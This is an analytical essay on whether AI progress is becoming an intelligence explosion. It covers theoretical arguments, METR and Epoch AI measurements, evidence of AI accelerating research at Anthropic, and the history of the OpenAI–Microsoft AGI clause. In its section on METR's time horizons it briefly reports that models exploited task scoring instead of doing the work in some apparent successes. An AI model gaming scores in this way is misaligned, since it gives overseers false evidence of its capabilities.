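This condition doesn't depend on the range of tasks a system can do. A is the ability to do AI research, so a narrow system with r = 2 would improve explosively, while a system that could do everything a human can, but with r = 0.5, would not.

The model treats research as pure thought, but researchers also have to train AI systems to find out whether their ideas work. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers will have to share the same chips. Some abilities also need data from the outside world, such as data on how patients respond to a treatment over several years. Finally, the model assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they duplicate one another's work.

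*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a fuller version of the model. It holds the supply of chips constant and assumes that doubling the amount of thinking done in parallel multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. Its middle value for p is 0.3, so twice as much thinking makes progress only 23% faster. Before any limit on software comes into play, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. At r = 2 that factor is 0.90, compared with 0.71 in the simple model. The threshold is still r = 1, but above it doubling times shrink more slowly than in the simple model.

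### Chollet's case that intelligence depends on its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, Chollet attacked the whole argument and denied that general intelligence exists. He held that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a human's for being human, and he doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone can't raise it without limit, just as speeding up the conveyor belt can't endlessly raise a factory's output.

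He supported this partly with the no-free-lunch theorem, which has little force in a world with regular patterns. His historical evidence is better. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have faced few intellectual challenges. Most people with exceptionally high IQs today don't solve major unsolved problems. Chollet concluded that it is civilisation that improves itself, through the work of countless people, and that AI will contribute to this process without changing its character.

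Yudkowsky's best reply is that Chollet infers "a lot of experience is necessary" from "some experience is necessary". An AI might have to practise before it could control an octopus's body, but this would hardly slow it down if three days were enough. Yudkowsky also thinks that, because all human brains share one basic design, we can learn little about other kinds of mind from the variation among humans, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to what humans could do.

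His main example is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and today's masters learned it as children from stronger players. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and surpassed all of these masters after playing against itself for three days. This refutes any general rule that one system can't outdo what a civilisation has accumulated.

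We may not be able to learn much about AI research from the example of Go. A computer can play millions of games of Go and determine who won each one. It can check a mathematical proof or a short program almost as easily, but to find out whether a new training method works on a very large model, somebody has to train one. The parts of AI research that resemble Go could speed up enormously and then be held up by the slower parts.

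Chollet also claimed that science makes only linear progress despite its many feedback loops. Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world GDP shows otherwise. The graph does show that a complex system can grow exponentially, but exponential growth corresponds to r = 1, where each doubling takes as long as the last. Yudkowsky broadly accepts the claim about recent science but blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified agent. The graph is not evidence for that expectation, though it may be correct.

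### Harder ideas and slower parts

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, instead grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level of it. He then argues against the claims about explosive growth. One can therefore accept that machines may become generally intelligent without accepting that their intelligence will grow explosively.

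He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

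The growth model already allows for this. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more effort than the last, but progress accelerates because the supply of effort grows even faster. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Over some 21 doublings, each one took about 14% more research than the last. In the model, acceleration stops only when the increase reaches 100%, so progress would have sped up if chips had been able to do the research themselves, in proportion to their transistors. This isn't an estimate of r for AI, because transistors don't do research, but it shows that ideas can get steadily harder to find while r stays well above 1.

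Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. This weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. An explosion depends on how much research a system can do, which chess ratings don't measure. Thorstad is right, though, to ask believers in an explosion to define intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

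The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the other tenth doesn't change, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Yudkowsky guesses that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might make progress fifty times faster, which is about what would happen if 2% of the work couldn't be sped up. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. This is 900 times as much thinking, but their middle estimate is that software would improve eight times as fast if the number of chips stayed the same.

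Philosophical defences of the intelligence explosion offer less support than one would expect. David Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was not so different from an average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many people more intelligent than Turing also lacked his talent for design. Bostrom defines the rate of progress as the effort that goes into improving AI divided by AI's resistance to improvement, which he calls "recalcitrance". This definition is sensible, but Thorstad finds little in Bostrom's scenarios to show that recalcitrance would stay low for long.

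Past acceleration is also a poor guide to future growth. World population once grew so fast that, in a famous 1960 model, it became infinite in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the population in 2026 is about eight billion.

Davidson and Houlden make a better case than the earlier defenders because they try to estimate the quantities involved. They simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research at a company, with r starting at a middle value of 1.2 and falling as software approaches an upper limit. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

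Much of that 60% comes from the initial jump in speed. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up that held steady for a year would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall. This would pass the three-year mark even if r were exactly 1 and progress did not accelerate after the jump. AI could therefore advance that much in a year without an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

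The two sides are also partly discussing events of different sizes. Thorstad asks for strong evidence before anyone believes in a machine that exceeds humans by as much as humans exceed mice. Davidson and Houlden's forecast of three years of progress in one year is a much smaller claim, and someone could consistently accept it while rejecting Bostrom's scenarios of a takeoff within days. Neither Thorstad's objections nor Davidson and Houlden's model uses a measure of generality. The model represents AI capability as a single number for how good a system is at AI research.

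### AGI without an explosion

Many people use "AGI" without implying explosive growth, and the following three definitions don't include a rate of growth. OpenAI defined AGI in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024, updated July 2026) describes a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. The "coffee test", which Scientific American says people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home.

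Some people have used the term AGI for products already on sale. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he knew AGI when he saw it, and Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, called o3 a "jagged AGI". Both were describing what o3 could do for users at the time.

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to claims like these by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb had unmistakably worked, and it changed world politics at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither as obvious nor as immediate in its effects. They see no threshold of capability at which everything changes, and they note that electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy.

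Slow adoption is a good argument against sudden mass unemployment. It is a weaker argument against an explosion inside an AI company, which can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt them. For that case, proponents of this argument point to other bottlenecks: limits on computing power and money, the slow collection of data that involves people, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. They note that AI already automates a significant part of AI research, but say this doesn't mean the process can speed up without limit. They concede that they could be wrong.

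AI Snake Oil treats AGI and recursive self-improvement as separate developments, either of which could arrive long before the other. Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement, but a definition of AGI can't serve as one. A company could build a model that meets the definition without its research speeding up, or automate its research with a model that fails the definition, so a warning system should track the pace of research.

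## What the record shows about the pace of progress

If models improved suddenly when they became broad, a graph of their abilities should have a step around the release of GPT-3 in 2020 or GPT-4 in 2023. If progress is exponential, each doubling should take as long as the last. If AI is taking over AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next, the doublings should keep getting shorter. A new training method or a burst of spending could also shorten the doubling time once, after which it would stay constant.

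### Why an early explosion looks like an exponential

In the simple growth model, r is the number of times capability doubles when total research effort doubles, and an explosion requires r above 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes four months, the next two take about 3.6 and 3.2 months, so capability grows eightfold in 10.7 months. Steady four-month doublings would give 6.4-fold growth in the same time. The best available measurements can be uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is too much to distinguish eightfold from 6.4-fold growth.

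The feedback from AI speeding up AI research is also weak at first. While people do most of the research, speeding up the small share done by AI has little effect on the overall pace. Steady growth in staff and chips produces a smooth curve whether or not an explosion follows, so a long straight trend is weak evidence that the trend will continue.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Without such a scale, "exponential" describes a measure of capability, not capability itself. The two main long-run measures cover many of the same models, yet one grows exponentially and the other in a straight line. A change of pace that appears on both at about the same date is better evidence of how progress is changing than the shape of either curve.

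### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the exponential measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes, which in simplified form is

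p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds on half of tasks. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours. It also doesn't cover everything a professional does in that time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people METR timed had about as much background as a new hire. Agents do worse on messier work.

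| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | not given |
| Best model, April 2026 | about 17 hours | not given |

The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the fourth from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the last from the data-visualisation group Globaia.

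From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days (a factor of about 3.6 a year), with no obvious jump when models became broad. Growth has been faster more recently. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 (a factor of about 7 a year) and 89 days for models since 2024 (about 17 a year). According to Metavert, a later fit for the period since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

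An explosion would make doubling times shorter, but some of the measured shortening came from a change in the test. METR had just revised its tasks, and the old set gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. METR has also compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a definite date, and the exponential fitted much better. That comparison only included models up to March 2025, so it isn't evidence about later growth.

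The measure then became unreliable at its upper end. METR warns against trusting values above 16 hours with this set of tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers also judged at least 16% of one set of apparent successes on tasks of that length illegitimate, because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

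In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. The models designed no new tests of AI that METR's staff considered useful when asked to do so, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

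### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty benchmarks. It uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and gives each model one score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best models without that kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. This speedup is the clearest break in the long-run record. It came when developers learned to train models to reason at length, some eighteen months after GPT-4 had shown that one model could do a very wide range of tasks.

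In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures, including this index and METR's time horizons. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three, coinciding with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI cautioned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, because the long-running benchmarks lean towards programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best on those subjects, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

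There may have been a second break in the trend in late 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June (90% interval about 159 to 166), close to the existing trend. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, a gain of 11.5 points in about five months, compared with the roughly 6 expected from the trend. But Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models, and GPT-4's score differs by four points between the two sets of figures, so part of the gain may come from recalculation.

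A real jump can also be confined to one skill. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had initially withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. It was unclear whether it was also much better at finding flaws, because spending on the search for them had risen along with the number reported. Seven months is a large lead for one model, but it would indicate an explosion only if later models pulled further and further ahead of the old trend.

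### A doubling at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

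Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards on the company's version of the Epoch index. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

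Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's own public estimate had been lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

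People who accept the numbers still disagree about the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that its unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. Mythos may have been a much larger model than its predecessors, in which case the jump came partly from its size and won't necessarily recur.

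### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work of building its models Claude does. It divided this work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate its own share of each. Globaia reports that Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request and leaving a person to approve the result. None of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings were within one level of staff members' ratings 97% of the time.

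Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Another study, summarized in METR's *Notes*, gives reason to worry about quality because it found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

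Even a doubling of researchers' productivity would not double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. If each contributes half and training runs keep growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better software takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of chips for experiments is fixed, the pace of software improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

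Cotra uses a range of four to nine, and raises it to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. If we start instead from Kwa's minimum, where researchers are twice as productive, the same arithmetic has software improving 1.4 times as fast and overall progress speeding up by only about 20%. The figures on code alone are therefore not enough to support METR's doubling. Reaching it would require much larger gains in researchers' productivity, for which the public evidence is mostly informal.

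### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment.

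Then, in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. Kavukcuoglu could also have been referring to newer models. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and DeepMind measured steady progress while METR measured a doubling at Anthropic.

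The difference between the companies may be real, or they may be measuring different things. OpenAI also belongs in this comparison, though its place is unclear. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding is consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying, but his judgment is much weaker evidence than an index or an outside assessment.

### What happened when researchers took AI away

A controlled trial can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes at a company. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

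METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most. METR therefore considered the results unreliable and began changing the design. The true benefit was probably larger than the measured one, but the trial can't show by how much.

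In METR (2026), a survey on how people use AI, respondents said that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. The earlier trial is a good reason not to take such self-reports at face value. Still, both trials used tools that predate Mythos, and neither studied researchers inside a leading AI company. They show that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their own work, but they don't show that the effect at Anthropic in late 2026 was small.

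### What we know about r

Whether progress will keep accelerating depends on r, not on the size of a one-time boost from AI. Davidson and Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 for r and a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simple model, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the low end and 0.6 times as long at the high end. If we spread our belief evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is about 58%.

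METR's data on Anthropic can't narrow this down much. The condition applies to a company where AI does all the research, but Claude led only about a quarter of the work at Anthropic. Staff, chips and spending also changed in the same period. The observed doubling could come from a large boost with little feedback, or from a smaller boost that has begun to compound.

According to Globaia, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario AI 2027, fed METR's result into their own model and estimated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. All six now expect that at some point in 2027 an AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgment of its best people. They call the analysis highly preliminary. It also depends on METR's result reflecting a compounding effect rather than a one-time jump, and METR's assessment doesn't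 yet establish which it is.

### Thirty-two theorems and 2.1 percent

The best evidence of an abrupt change comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, including the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, slightly less than the share among human results, so AI was not just disproving false conjectures.

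A steady rise in ability can produce a sudden wave of results. If a flood rises one inch an hour through a town where most houses stand at nearly the same height, the houses stay dry for a long time, and then most of them flood within a few hours. Famous open problems may be similarly close in difficulty, since each was just too hard for the best mathematicians. ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within a year, and scores on any test with a maximum can rise this way as models pass the difficulty of its tasks.

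Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI. Computers can check formal proofs, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning and makes it easy for many agents to try different approaches. Much of AI research is harder to check.

Productivity data give the opposite impression. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). This would be very hard to explain if AI had already transformed most work.

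But it is poor evidence about what happens inside AI companies. The few thousand people who build leading models could become ten times as productive without visibly moving a statistic that covers more than a hundred million workers. Businesses also take years to reorganise around a new technology. Part of the explanation may be that the models still aren't good enough at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

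### Jump, exponential or explosion

The record contradicts the idea that breadth itself set off an explosion. LLMs could already handle a very wide range of tasks by 2023, when the index was rising more slowly than it has since. Someone who thinks today's models still lack true general intelligence can say that the explosion is still to come, and past progress can't refute that. But they can't also cite the breadth of current models as a sign that it has begun.

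There is good evidence that progress has been faster since 2024, at least on work that a computer can check. There is also reasonable evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research at Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can verify by how much. DeepMind's index has stayed steady, so the same may not be true of every company. This evidence already counts against the view that harder ideas or a shortage of chips would cancel out AI's help from the start. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although the analysis behind that judgment is among the material Anthropic removed.

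The evidence doesn't show that the acceleration feeds on itself strongly enough to become an intelligence explosion. People still approve the work that Claude leads. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The weakness on judgment in METR's newer tasks is also relevant, because much of the work left to people is choosing which research to pursue.

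The possibilities should become easier to distinguish during 2027. If the doubling at Anthropic was a one-time jump, the company's index would rise roughly 30 points that year, equal to about two years of progress at the old pace. If the doubling compounds as in the AI Futures Project's model, the index would rise 60 to 75 points, equal to four or five years of progress at the old pace.

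## What the word does in companies, contracts and policy

Executives at two other companies announced that AGI had arrived while METR's team was still examining Anthropic's data. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

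Most of what Brockman said that day was more careful. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said he had once expected a single big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces. When a reporter asked whether Astra marked its arrival, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI made no formal declaration. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) left out these qualifications, as did some other coverage.

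Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He said the model that counted might be the previous one, Astra or the next, but that "somewhere in there" OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about how people will use the term "AGI". When his interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman answered that whether memories go into the weights or into written notes was a detail, provided the system learns from its user and adapts. A critic who thinks lasting learning is what LLMs lack would call where the memories go the main issue.

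Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang said that AGI by that definition already existed (Fortune, 2026). He then dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, according to TechSpot. Investors seem to have agreed with the dismissal, since the rest of the headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg,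 2026) is about why the market didn't care.

### Ten tasks and many tests

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Both quotes are from Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which is about as critical of Marcus as of Huang. Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which compares an AI with a well-educated adult across ten abilities. In September he pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Forrester objects that several of these tasks would require something closer to superintelligence.

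The objection has some force. Marcus and Brundage had agreed that success on at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. One task is to learn a new video game quickly, which Astra can arguably do. But three others require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. A system that failed all three could score at most seven, so passing requires prize-level work in at least one field. Almost no human could pass either. The list is therefore a poor test of whether a system is general, though it is a good way to tell whether one is both broad and extraordinary.

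The AGI Society, which has run conferences on the subject for many years, published a review on 10 September. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. So it compared Astra's published results with tests proposed since 1950. These include the Lovelace test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't explain, and Nilsson's employment test, which concerns the jobs people do for pay. The only evidence on the Lovelace test and Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The review also lists benchmarks for household robots and self-driving cars.

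Whether Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the choice of test. It had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, but no scores on much of the rest. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. He was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but his standard for AGI was matching all human cognitive capabilities. Chen and colleagues would say that a few such gaps don't count against general intelligence, because people have gaps too.

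OpenAI could have used its charter's definition of AGI, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The natural evidence would be a test of such work, and OpenAI has built benchmarks for this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of them was missing from the launch. Its absence doesn't mean Astra did badly on it, but readers got a score for unfamiliar games instead of one for economically valuable work.

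### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

For almost seven years, OpenAI's executives could not have used the word so casually, because money depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI if OpenAI achieved it.

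OpenAI's board had the sole authority to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft could keep using the models it had but risked losing access to later ones, and it could not use OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one impressive model.

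"Outperform humans at most economically valuable work" is hard to enforce. Someone has to decide which work counts, which humans, and how much of it makes "most". In 2023 the companies agreed on something an accountant could check, though it became public only in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. (TechRepublic describes the profit threshold as a second trigger, alongside a declaration by the board.)

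A profit test doesn't measure generality in any of the senses researchers use. A narrow system that designed very lucrative drugs could pass it, while a system that could do every human job would fail if competitors offered the same thing cheaply. The test protected Microsoft from a declaration of AGI based on benchmark scores, which was presumably its purpose.

In October 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided, including rights to models built after AGI. But once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop paying a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its exclusive right to sell access to the models through its cloud service, Azure.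 Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they dropped both two months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause was removed. Asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

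| Terms from | Who decides that AGI exists | What the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no commercial rights to AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, with a profit test of about $100 billion | Microsoft risks losing access to later models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Revenue share, exclusive rights and access to research methods end |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

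Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. In the following quarter it recorded $10 billion, or about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Neither figure separates the revenue share at stake from OpenAI's payments for cloud computing, so the share was smaller than these totals.

When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, the remark did not commit OpenAI to anything. A year earlier, it would have raised a legal question with Microsoft. The remark may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence, because people use a word more freely when doing so has no consequences for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, Information Age reports.

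A much narrower label, "critical" for cybersecurity, did have consequences at the same launch. OpenAI's internal Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to particular dangerous abilities, and Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. This means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, and that it limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. None of this required deciding whether Astra was AGI. The EU's AI Act doesn't require that decision either, because its thresholds for general-purpose models depend on the tasks a model can do and the computation used to train it.

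### Value judgements and undefined systems

Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation and governance of AI at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's charter definition contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. By the usual accounting, caring for a parent at home is economically valuable work only if an agency pays for it. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson, who calls the whole matter "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

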